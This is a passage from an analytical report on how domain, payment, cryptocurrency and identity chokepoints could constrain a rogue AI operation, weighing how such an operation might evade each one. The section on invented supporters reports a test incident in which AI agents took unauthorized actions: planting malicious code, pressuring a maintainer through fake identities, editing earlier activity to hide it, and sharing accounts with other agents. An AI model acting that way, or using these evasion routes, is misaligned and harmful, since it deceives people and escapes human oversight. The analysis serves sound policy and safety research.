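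How much the operation gains depends on how often it loses a domain name. The table assumes that a site runs for a while, goes down, and returns after either 42 hours or one hour.

| How long each name lasts | Time online if the site returns in 42 hours | Time online if it returns in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 142 days (the gap between the two booter seizures) | 98.8% | Almost 100% |
| 6 days | 77% | 99% |
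| 1 day | 36% | 96% |

Automation gives an operation almost no advantage against police takedowns that come twice a year. It helps more when takedowns are fast, as ICANN's new rules are supposed to make registrars' responses to phishing. If registrars cut a name's life from six days to one, an operation run by people would lose more than half of its time online, while an automated one would lose about three percentage points. Automation would therefore cancel most of the benefit of the faster takedowns that Liu and colleagues asked for.

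Spammers had some of this automation long before AI agents. *Spam, Domain Names and Registrars*, an older talk, noted that anyone managing large numbers of spam domains might need software to register them. Agents can also handle the steps that vary by registrar, such as forms and questions from support staff.

In 2026 Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe introduced an arrangement that lets AI agents open accounts and register domains, which saves most users some typing. The agent must still pay for the domain, and a card or account in a verified person's name leads the police to that person, or to the victim if the identity is stolen.

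Even a real name on the account may not show who is responsible for an agent's actions. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, argue that those actions may not map cleanly onto a human principal. They recommend recording who authorized an agent to do what, and letting companies withdraw its permission as its behavior changes. A registrar could then suspend every name an agent had bought as soon as one appeared in a phishing report. This would disrupt an automated operation more than a slow one, since the automated one would probably have bought more names through the same account.

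An agent can register a thousand domain names in an afternoon, but that doesn't help customers who knew the old address find the new one. Phishing doesn't have this problem because each batch of messages carries its own link, so a rogue operation that relies on phishing would gain much more from automated registration than one that runs a shop.

Automated customers can also be slow to notice a seizure. About three months after the December 2022 seizures, attack orders to one seized site jumped to around 500 a day for some six weeks, and most carried the same access key. Vu and colleagues think the key probably belonged to a reseller whose system placed orders automatically. A capable agent would read the police notice, but a simple script it wrote and left running might not, and investigators would learn something about the buyer from each order.

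The December 2022 seizures had a lasting effect because 23 booters never returned. One operator wrote the next day that the income was risky and unsustainable, and two tried to sell their sites or find freelance work. Vu and colleagues don't separate fear of arrest from poor earnings, and both probably played a part, since most booters make trivial sums. Of the two, only poor earnings would give an AI operation a reason to quit. If all 48 booters had reopened, as all 11 did in May, they would have lost only a day or two and most of their visitors.

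## Payments

A criminal shop can replace a lost domain name in minutes, but it may need weeks to replace the bank account that takes its customers' card payments. How much losing such an account would disrupt a rogue AI operation depends on how the operation receives money, what form it keeps the money in, and what it buys.

| Step | Form of money | Who has to take part | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
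| Receiving | Card payment | The seller's bank and the card network | Close the account and keep money back |
| Receiving | Bank transfer | The recipient's bank | Reverse the transfer or freeze the account |
| Receiving | Cryptocurrency | The exchange that sells it to the victim, unless the victim already has some | Refuse the sale or warn the victim |
| Holding | Bank balance | The bank | Freeze it |
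| Holding | Stablecoin, a token tied to a currency such as the dollar | The company that issues it | Freeze it |
| Holding | Bitcoin or ether in the operation's own wallet | Nobody | Nothing, without the wallet's keys |
| Spending | Cryptocurrency paid directly to a supplier | The supplier | Refuse the sale |
| Spending | Cryptocurrency converted into bank money | An exchange and a bank | Ask who the customer is, refuse, or report |

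### The banks behind spam

When a customer pays a website by card, the website sends the card details to its bank, called the acquiring bank. That bank asks the customer's bank for approval over the Visa or Mastercard network, and the money follows about a day later. If the customer disputes the charge and the seller has vanished, the acquiring bank takes the loss. Many banks therefore turn away risky businesses, such as online pharmacies. Those that accept them may charge 10% of sales or more, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop, and often hold back another 10% of sales for 90 to 180 days.

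In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of a spammer's business that was hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam, visited the sites, and grouped them by affiliate program. These programs ran the shops, supplied the goods and handled the payments, while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission. The researchers then bought goods from the programs and, for 76 purchases, learned from their card issuer which bank had received the money.

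Only 13 banks appeared in those records, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the domain names, but about 900 other registrars were available, and names cost under $1 each in bulk. Opening a new bank account, by contrast, took days or weeks of checks. Some middlemen let sellers use accounts they had already arranged, but Levchenko and colleagues found none that would start in less than five days.

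The researchers kept ordering for another four months. Many programs changed banks in that time, but almost all moved to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. The researchers couldn't buy from every site, so the 95% figure rests on the assumption that each program used the same bank for all its sites. Their purchases supported this, with two small exceptions.

Some of these banks were in countries where selling the goods may have been legal, so American or European police could do little about them, but the card networks could do more. According to Krebs on Security (2012), banks' contracts with Visa and MasterCard forbid sales that are illegal in the buyer's country. A bank that neither contests a complaint nor stops the sales must pay fines that grow with each violation. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks that issue cards refuse to pay a listed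 set of foreign banks for certain goods. They thought investigators could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts. American banks had already restricted payments for online gambling in a similar way.

### When the accounts closed

In late 2011, brand owners began to use the complaint process systematically. An investigator would buy a product, find out which account took the payment, and report it to the card network. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked what happened to 25 pharmacy programs and 15 programs that sold counterfeit software. The study used 429 successful purchases, made over two years and processed through 30 banks, and the dates of about 170 complaints.

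In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next ordered from a program after one of its accounts went out of use. I calculated the percentages from McCoy and colleagues' counts.

| Next order | Pharmacy, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
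|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints pushed pharmacies to new banks but did not make them more likely to stop selling. Software sellers did worse, although the 38% figure represents only six of 16 accounts. The sellers' own messages are better evidence. In November 2011, one program told its spammers that its bank had "stopped working" and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum later wrote that every such program had closed.

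Savage (2013), a co-author of both studies, names Microsoft as the company that began complaining that month. The complaints covered all the software programs and every new account they opened. Even banks that specialized in risky businesses had no reason to take on such a customer, because they could expect trouble almost at once. Complaints against pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable. The complaints may not fully explain the software sellers' collapse, because a Latvian bank that some of the sellers used failed at about the same time for unrelated reasons.

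Two programs that sold counterfeit software kept their payment accounts by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of that brand, and no other owner did.

The pharmacies tried to avoid test purchases. Some asked new customers for identity documents, which also drove away real customers. One spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others sold only to existing customers, although an earlier study had found that repeat orders made up at most about 30% of sales. Many sellers or their payment companies disguised the sales with false category codes. The share of pharmacy transactions with the correct code fell from almost 90% when the study began in 2010 to about 30% in its last two months. A false code was itself a violation, so a bank could close the account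 without waiting for a brand's owner to complain.

McCoy (2016) described companies that processed payments for counterfeiters, built systems to detect test buyers, and shared blacklists of them. AI agents could do this screening cheaply, but investigators could also use agents to make many more test purchases.

Some sellers that lost their card accounts tried other ways to get paid, including PayPal, money transfers and Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues say that, by all accounts, the software sellers' attempts failed. Customers could buy from a competitor that still took cards, and few of them had any Bitcoin in 2012.

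Card processing comes close to passing all five tests of a chokepoint for a fraudulent shop. The shop needs it for every sale, few banks will provide it, and investigators can detect misuse for the price of a small order. Card contracts also bind banks in places police can't reach, and most customers won't pay another way. Ransomware operations don't take cards, so this chokepoint doesn't affect them.

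### What an account costs to lose

Suppose the instance in the worked example earns its $700 a day from card sales. A 10% fee takes $70, and the bank holds back another $70, which the operation never receives if the account closes before the 90-to-180-day holding period ends. The daily surplus after paying for chips falls from $220 to $80, so the instance has to last 12.5 days instead of 4.5 to repay a $1,000 setup cost.

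The operation might still make more money than a human-run one. Pharmacy programs typically paid their spammers 40% of sales, or $280 out of every $700. An AI operation that found its own customers would save that commission, which is twice what the bank took in fees and holdback.

The loss grows with the size of the operation. With 100 instances, the bank would hold $630,000 after 90 days or $1.26 million after 180. This agrees fairly well with McCoy and colleagues, who say the money forfeited at a bank could exceed $1 million.

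Automation does little to shorten the wait for a new account because the bank causes the delay, whereas booters' operators caused most of their own delay in replacing a domain. If each account lasts 30 days and the next takes three weeks to open, the operation can sell only 59% of the time, even if its agents apply within a second of losing the old one. A seller can avoid the gap by keeping several accounts open, as one large pharmacy program did with four banks. But each account needs its own application, and an agent has to give the bank a name, which is the subject of the next section.

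An AI operation has one advantage over a human gang while it can't take payments. The gang must keep paying its staff or risk losing them. Agents lose nothing by waiting, so the AI operation can switch off its machines and pay the setup cost again when it has an account.

### Money mules

A thief who steals from bank accounts doesn't have to sell anything, but *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that stolen passwords are worth much less than people assume. Regulation E, a US rule, guarantees that customers get their money back when someone steals their password, so banks can reverse transfers that a thief makes with it. If nobody can reverse a transfer, the sender usually can't disown it later.

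A thief who has a victim's bank password still needs a money mule, who receives the stolen money in their own account and passes it on. The bank can reverse the transfer from the victim, but the mule sends the money on willingly and can't undo that transfer. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the thief is really stealing from the mule, and uses the victim's password only to convince the mule to send the money.

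*Phishing and Money Mules* calls the recruitment of mules the true bottleneck in online fraud. For example, a thief with 10,000 passwords and 20 mules who are each good for one transfer can steal 20 times, and another 10,000 passwords would not raise that number. AI agents that steal passwords faster would therefore not let the thief steal more often.

Agents could recruit money mules, since this mostly takes persuasive messages and many mules don't know they are helping a criminal. I don't know of good evidence on how much this would increase the supply of mules. Each mule still has a bank account in a real name, and a bank that reverses one transfer has a reason to block the next. A mule could also inform on the operation, as a hired courier could, and police can learn a lot from a mule's bank records even if the mule says nothing.

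The argument is about thefts that the victim didn't authorize. Regulation E generally doesn't protect a customer whom a fraudster persuades to send the money. This kind of fraud doesn't need a mule to make the payment final, but it still needs somebody's account to receive the money, unless the criminals ask for cryptocurrency.

### Wallets without names

A cryptocurrency wallet consists of a pair of keys, very large numbers that any computer can generate. The public key determines the address where the wallet receives money, and the private key signs payments from that address. The computers that maintain the ledger check that the signature matches the address and that the address has enough money, but they do not require a name. Marino and Juels (2026) note in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that a government would need control of most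 of those computers to stop a payment.

Cryptocurrency suits AI agents, which have trouble opening bank accounts. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the US Treasury's 2013 guidance treats businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only hold and spend it. The duty to identify customers therefore falls on exchanges, which convert cryptocurrency to and from bank money.

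Anyone can see the amount of each Bitcoin payment and the sending and receiving addresses, which is how Gray and colleagues traced the salaries paid by the Conti ransomware group. If an exchange knows who owns one of the addresses, investigators can often work out who controls others. When the owner is an AI, tracing payments may not lead to a person, but it still leads to whatever the AI bought.

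The price of bitcoin or ether can fall by a third in a few months, while an operation's rent is usually in dollars. Stablecoins solve this problem, but their issuers can freeze them without the owner's private key. The issuer does this by adding the owner's address to a blocklist in the program that runs the token.

The GENIUS Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to use this ability when they receive a lawful order. The act defines a lawful order as one from a court or authorized federal agency that requires a company to seize, freeze, burn (destroy) or block the transfer of stablecoins it has issued. According to a Senate Banking Committee fact sheet on the bill, issuers must keep the technical ability to comply, including foreign issuers whose tokens trade in the United States. The act takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after regulators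 issue their final rules if that is sooner, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

An order must specify the tokens or accounts to freeze, so investigators must first find the address. An agent can create a new address for free, though the ledger shows when it moves its tokens there. Success then depends mostly on speed, as it does with domain names. An issuer also checks only the customers who buy tokens from it or redeem them, and the tokens may afterwards pass through many wallets whose owners it has never dealt with.

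Issuers froze tokens long before the act. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, says it has frozen more than $3 billion over links to crime, but this figure doesn't measure how much criminal money got through. A single freeze could shut down an operation that holds most of its savings in stablecoins. In the worked example, such a freeze would stop the ten loss-making instances that relied on savings as soon as their prepaid rent ran out.

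### Money that nobody can freeze

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that observers can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. It runs as a set of smart contracts, programs that run automatically on the ledger, and its developers gave up the power to change the main ones. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered money through it.

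In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning programs used by the crypto mixer Tornado Cash. Sanctions law lets the government block property, and the court held that programs nobody can own, control or change are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success against Roman Storm, one of the mixer's developers. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

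If a rogue AI wrote and released a similar program, prosecutors would have no developer to charge. US law would still allow the government to bring a forfeiture case against the AI's cryptocurrency itself, without convicting an owner. However, a court order to forfeit bitcoin can't be carried out until somebody obtains the keys.

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows that a public ledger may do little to stop stolen money from moving. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion, most of it in ether, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Investigators around the world were watching the addresses, but within about a month the hackers had converted most of the money into bitcoin, largely through services that run without customer accounts. Under 4% of the money had been frozen by April, when Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators could still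 trace about 69% and had lost track of 28%.

North Korea's hackers have a state that protects them and human launderers who help them cash out. An AI would start with neither, but it would probably steal far less and attract fewer investigators. The Bybit case is good evidence that freezing can fail against a fast, skilled thief who avoids stablecoins, but weaker evidence about how often ordinary criminals get away.

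### Paying for computing without a bank

Police catch many launderers when they convert cryptocurrency to bank money through an exchange or broker. Human thieves usually need this step to buy things such as houses or cars. An AI whose only goal is to keep running may never need it if its computing supplier accepts cryptocurrency.

Some suppliers of hosted models and servers accept cryptocurrency, and Qu and colleagues argue that a self-sovereign agent would depend on them. *Crypto x AI* acknowledges that cryptocurrency has little traction in payments generally, so an agent that can pay only this way is shut out of most of the economy. But the instance in the worked example spends most of its revenue on chips, and a few willing suppliers could provide those. They might charge more, which would count toward the illegality markup.

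The supplier still has to pay for electricity and buildings, usually with bank money. It therefore needs an exchange that knows who it is, and a government can require the supplier to check its customers. If the agent spends cryptocurrency directly, the bank is one step further away but still involved. Stablecoins could weaken this link. Marino and Juels point out that they are increasingly replacing ordinary currency in transactions, so a supplier might one day pay its bills with them.

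A company that pays a ransom usually buys the cryptocurrency first, using a bank and an exchange that know who it is. Either could intervene before the AI agent receives anything, but a desperate victim may insist on paying.

An operation that shares its income with a person has another weakness, because that person would presumably want to spend the money on ordinary things and would then need an exchange, as other criminals do. In one model that Qu and colleagues describe, each agent keeps a wallet for its own expenses and sends part of its surplus, as a sort of tax, to a wallet it shares with its developer. They think arrangements that pay the developer are likely to appear early, because developers have a reason to build them.

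Smart contracts may also help agents deal with suppliers whom they can't sue or threaten, and who may not trust them. An agent can put the payment into a program that releases it only on delivery, which protects both sides. Marino and Juels worry that this would make it easier for agents to recruit criminals. Smart contracts work best when a program can check the delivery, such as a file that must match a known code. A program would have more trouble telling whether a rented server was any good or whether a courier had dropped off a parcel.

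### Finance as an off-switch

Denton's 2025 post *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* makes the broadest case for payment as a chokepoint. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England, and the post appeared on its staff blog, which does not speak for the Bank. He notes that most proposals for controlling AI concern model training. Once a model is in use, there may be no single machine to switch off. An agent that can spend money can do much more, including hire people and buy the computing power to copy itself, so withdrawing its access to payments could work as a "kill switch".

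Denton argues that finance is a suitable chokepoint because payments are easy to count, a few companies handle most of them, and those companies can detect and block transactions. Here he draws on Farrell and Newman's work on network hubs. Banks already have to monitor and block transactions to prevent money laundering and enforce sanctions. Regulators could also loosen the controls if agents turned out to be harmless.

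Under one proposal, agents' wallets would be registered, regulators could limit what agents buy or how much they spend, and payment companies would flag unusual activity. Authorities might also arrange in advance to cut agents off in an emergency. Humans would remain as free as they are now to pay for what they like.

Wallet registration and spending caps would work well for agents with a sponsor. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him, which a spending cap would have prevented. A rogue agent, however, has no reason to register its wallet. Marino and Juels add that observers may be unable to tell whether an agent or a person controls an address, so a rule for agents' wallets would be hard to enforce against an agent that claimed to be human. A bank can still freeze an account for fraud, whether a person or an agent controls it.

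Denton argues that agents using cryptocurrency would still face chokepoints, because most economic activity depends on regulated finance, agents must convert their money at some point, and even decentralized networks tend to develop hubs such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. Marino and Juels agree that governments can exert control through exchanges, but think this control is incomplete because some exchanges check customers poorly or operate where no rules apply, and mixers can hide where money came from. They conclude that some harm from agents with cryptocurrency may be impossible to prevent, though they concede that the need to convert money undermines both the anonymity and the independence that cryptocurrency offers. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments.

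They disagree mainly about how much an agent has to buy from people who want to be paid in bank money. Denton's claim that an agent without financial access cannot act "at a meaningful scale" seems right for an operation that runs shops, hires people and ships goods, but is much less convincing for one that extorts cryptocurrency and spends it on servers. Denton says enforcement only has to be strict enough to hinder unwanted behavior, not perfect. The switch could meet that standard by limiting many operations without ending all of them.

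### Payment systems built for agents

Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have all announced ways for agents to pay on a customer's behalf. Two open protocols, x402 and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), affect a rogue agent differently.

x402 lets a website charge an agent for each request. The site replies with a price, the agent pays in stablecoins, and the site sends what the agent asked for. The agent needs a wallet but no account with the seller. This removes a chokepoint, because a seller can close an account but gains little by blocking a wallet address that the agent can replace for free. It also makes the stablecoin's issuer a more important chokepoint. Marino and Juels note that the issuers of USDC and Tether, two major stablecoins, can freeze funds selectively.

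AP2, from Google and a group of payment companies, focuses on proving that a person authorized the purchase. The user signs a digital instruction stating what the agent may buy, and the seller and payment company can check it. This gives a rogue agent little help unless it steals someone's authorization or keeps using one that its sponsor forgot to cancel. AP2 can also carry stablecoin payments through an extension based on x402.

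Marino and Juels suggest that stablecoin issuers could ask for evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan in a phone app, when a payment looks abnormal. They also want research into how agents might trick people into giving approval. This check would affect ordinary users too, and an agent that paid for its servers in small, regular amounts might never trigger it. The instance in the worked example would pay $20 an hour for its chips, which would look much like any other customer's bill.

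## Legal identity

Before a bank opens an account, it asks who the customer is. Four kinds of identity are relevant to an AI agent, and suppliers don't all ask for the same one. A verified account is a login that a website has tied to a working phone number or email address. A person's documents, such as a passport, show that a particular human exists. A registered company can own property and owe money in its own name, separately from the people behind it. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, which humans and companies have and software does not.

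| Identity | What it unlocks | What a supplier usually checks | What an operation without it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified account | Email, social media, marketplaces, small servers | A code sent to a phone or inbox | Use its own crypto wallet, or machines and accounts it has stolen |
| A person's documents | Bank and exchange accounts, salaried jobs, larger cloud quotas | A photo of the document and a scan of the face | Buy from sellers who take cryptocurrency and don't ask |
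| Registered company | Business bank accounts, card processing, leases, the largest cloud quotas | The public register and the names of owners or directors | Trade under one person's name, on a smaller scale |
| Legal personhood | Contracts, property and lawsuits in the agent's own name | Whether the law recognizes it | Act through a company or a person |

An operation without a legal identity could still break into servers, run an open-weight model on them, extort cryptocurrency and spend it. It couldn't take card payments, hold dollars in a bank or enforce a contract.

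### Phone numbers for ten cents

Most websites let a new user sign up by entering a code sent to a phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index of their daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

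| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Price of a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |

A thousand American verifications cost about as much as 13 hours of chip time for the instance in the worked example. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. So a government can make fake accounts 19 times more expensive than in the US by regulating phone shops, although $5 still wouldn't deter a criminal who earns hundreds of dollars from each account.

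Buyers can often avoid the expensive countries. Facebook users can't easily tell where somebody registered an account, so a Russian number is good enough for an account aimed at Americans. But WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, and verifications for them cost far more ($1.02 and $0.89 on average, against $0.08 for Meta). These prices rose by 15% and 12% in the month before national elections, probably because people running influence campaigns needed local numbers.

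When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At the average US price per attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 with the worse vendor and at most 29 cents with the better one. The success rates differ largely because platforms have learned to block cheap virtual numbers, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

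Laws can restrict these vendors, but sales usually move elsewhere. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain outlawed SIM farms in April 2025, but the study ended too soon to show the effect.

These prices cover only the phone code. The index includes payment apps and cryptocurrency exchanges, but exchanges usually require documents before customers can move much money.

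### Invented supporters

A new account has no history, so an agent that wants to influence people may have to invent one. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* describes agents that tried this during a test. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and switching off the developers' cyber misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

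In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

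The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. A member of the public who had received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI's security staff noticed the agent on July 28, three days after the activity began, because it was sending data through Tor. They shut down the runs within an hour.

The agent could create as many names as it liked, but they didn't help because the maintainer's decision depended on the code. Fake supporters would help more where the number of supporters matters, as in product reviews. AISI takes little comfort from the outcome, saying that the margin was narrow in several cases and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agent.

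The agents also passed on identities. One left public messages inviting other agents to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Anyone with the password can use such an account, so catching the agent that opened it may not stop others from using it. But reuse lets investigators connect everyone who has used the same account.

AISI can't say how often agents would behave this way elsewhere, or to what extent this one believed it was dealing with real people. A mistake in some of the prompts led agents to think the task had no permitted solution. AISI is also the main source for its own incident. Scientific American reported that AISI declined interview requests, although GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms.

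### Borrowed names

North Korea's remote IT workers provide the best evidence on what it takes to work under someone else's identity. Thousands of them, mostly in China and Russia, take jobs with foreign companies under other people's names and hand over most of their pay. UN experts estimated in 2024 that they earned between $250 million and $600 million a year.

A stolen American identity passes a background check because the records are real, but the employer then mails a laptop to an American address, where somebody has to receive it, plug it in and keep it online. Christina Chapman did this from her home in Arizona. According to the US Justice Department, her scheme used 68 stolen identities to place workers at more than 300 companies between 2020 and 2023 and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

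Other Americans have let the workers use their identities. Three men who pleaded guilty in November 2025 also kept company laptops in their homes, and two of them took drug tests for the workers. One, a soldier at the time, made at least $51,000, and the other two made $3,450 and $4,500. The employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, so the three identities cost the workers around 5% of their income.

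That is a much smaller markup than MaxiDed's customers paid for servers. An AI system could replace the North Korean programmer in such a scheme, but not Chapman. Police can find each host from a delivery address, and the host can then tell them where the pay went. North Korea also had years to recruit its hosts.

Employers sometimes detect a false identity from the new worker's behavior. In 2024, KnowBe4, a security training company, hired an applicant after four video interviews and a background check. He was using a stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 caught him because his new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, so an impostor who simply did the job would have lasted longer.

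### Faces on a screen

Banks that sign up customers online usually ask for a photo of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face. Software can now imitate both. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on a service that sold pictures of fake identity documents for $15 each, and the site used one to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. That November FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, told banks that their reports of suspected deepfakes had been increasing since 2023. These reports include only the attempts that banks noticed, so they don't measure how many succeeded.

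Live video is harder to fake than a photo, but not by much. In April 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks said that one of its researchers, with no image-editing experience and a five-year-old computer, had made a deepfake for live job interviews in 70 minutes. Fooling an interviewer may be easier than fooling software that looks for deepfakes. Models had trouble with identity checks in AISI's earlier tests, and that trouble will probably shrink first where the check requires only a picture.

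Modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing government has digitally signed. A bank that reads the chip can tell that the passport is genuine, and no image generator can forge the signature. A fraudster then needs a real passport, stolen or lent, and a convincing copy of its owner's face. Where banks require the chip, fraudsters therefore still depend on people who supply real identities.

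In the worked example, an operation with 100 instances on separate accounts loses about five accounts a day, so it needs about 1,825 new identities a year if it can't reuse old ones. Chapman's scheme used 68 in three years. Data thieves sell personal details in far greater numbers than the operation needs, but details alone aren't enough if every account requires a passport and a face. Such a requirement would probably limit the operation's size, while a phone code would add a few dollars a day to its costs.

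### Why software is not a person

The law recognizes humans as persons, and recognizes other bodies, such as companies, when a statute or court grants them that status. No statute or court has done so for AI. American lawyers generally follow the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, which treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions in a way that nobody foresaw, the user bears the consequences. An agent with no user doesn't fit this scheme, because if it signs a lease, the landlord has no other party to the contract to sue.

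Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from the legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah forbade its government bodies to recognize AI as a person. These laws also deny personhood to animals and inanimate objects. A 2025 Ohio bill would go further and stop AI systems from owning property or running companies.

### The company without members

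Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software can get most of the benefits of personhood without being a person. He first set out the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American form of company. Its owners are called members, and its internal rules are in a private operating agreement that courts will generally enforce. Bayern argues in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) that such an agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm decides.

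*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) defends each of four steps by which software could come to control a company. First, a person forms an LLC as its only member. Second, they adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software determines. Third, they transfer the software and its equipment to the company. Fourth, they leave, and the company has no members. The software is still not a legal person, but it makes every decision for a company that is one and can sign contracts, own property, sue and be sued. The software would have to know how to hire a lawyer, since a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit loses by default.

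Few people dispute the first three steps, but there is disagreement over whether the company survives the fourth. *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer 2018) points out that New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons". It argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, and that courts wouldn't tolerate an LLC without members. Bayern replies that a definition can't override the statute's other rules for companies that lose their members. New York allows such a company 180 days, or whatever other period its operating agreement provides.

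Bayern has the stronger argument on the text of the New York statute. But a judge could easily conclude that lawmakers wrote the grace period for companies whose owner has died, and few judges would want to be the first to give a machine control of a company. Bayern said in Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that the technique already works, though he granted that everything in law is subject to dispute.

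Bayern also proposes fallbacks. Two LLCs could own each other, so that each formally has a member. Or a company could have so many members, under such demanding voting rules, that they could never agree to interfere. One permissive state might be enough, because courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. In a short piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) therefore expects that other states would have to accept what that state allows.

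The law professor Lynn LoPucki objects on different grounds. He wrote in 2018 that the "survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises. Bayern answers that he is describing the statutes as they stand, and that legislatures can repeal them. The state bans on AI personhood don't repeal them, at least on their face, because under Bayern's scheme the legal person is the company, not the AI.

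Other countries are stricter. A British company must have at least one human director, according to *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* by Bayern, Burri and colleagues. A British limited liability partnership might continue for a while after its members left, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and nobody could sign its accounts. Most German scholars accept a memberless company only as a stage before dissolution. A Swiss foundation could house an autonomous system, but it would have human trustees and permanent government oversight.

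A rogue operation would gain less from such a company than a lawful self-sovereign agent would. It would have to persuade or deceive someone into founding the company, which would then give victims a defendant and give the police an address. A criminal who wants a company for a few months can instead put a hired person's name on the form. Bayern notes that an algorithm, or whoever promotes it, could list a false member.

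Lawmakers are now considering more orderly versions. According to Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), Argentina's Congress has a pending proposal from President Javier Milei for companies run by AI agents, and Delaware introduced a bill in July 2026 for an "Artificial Intelligence Company". In the general model they describe, humans create and own the company, and agents do all the work.

Hadfield and colleagues see some advantages in giving an agent its own company, since customers could sue the company and tax offices could tax it. They doubt that accountability requires such a company, because existing company and liability law can reach the people behind an agent. They also worry that owners would use the company to escape blame. None of this helps an agent that has no owner.

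### Who has to be named

In 2021 the US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act so that investigators could find out who was behind shell companies. It would have required about 32 million companies to report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only about 12,000 foreign companies still had to report. State registers don't supply the missing information. Under the model LLC law that many states have adopted, the founder files little more than the company's name, its address and an agent to receive legal papers, and the operating agreement stays private.

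Since 2018, American banks have had to record anyone who owns at least a quarter of a company that opens an account, and one individual who controls or manages the company. A memberless company could truthfully report no owners, but it would have nobody to name as the person in control. This gives a bank a stronger reason to refuse the company than anything in company law does. The company could still rent servers and buy domain names from suppliers that don't have to collect this information.

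Britain has tightened its identity checks for companies. Until recently, anyone could register a company under a false name. Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the national register, and existing directors got a year to do the same. The rule also covers the people who ultimately control a company.

The British identity check confirms that a director is a real person, but not that he runs the company. Someone willing to lend his name to a North Korean programmer for $4,500 would presumably lend it to a company too. However, he would have to use his real name, and Companies House gives each verified person a single code, so somebody who fronts for 200 companies is easy to spot. An operation that can use a company from any country can avoid the check by forming one in an American state.

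### Identifiers for agents

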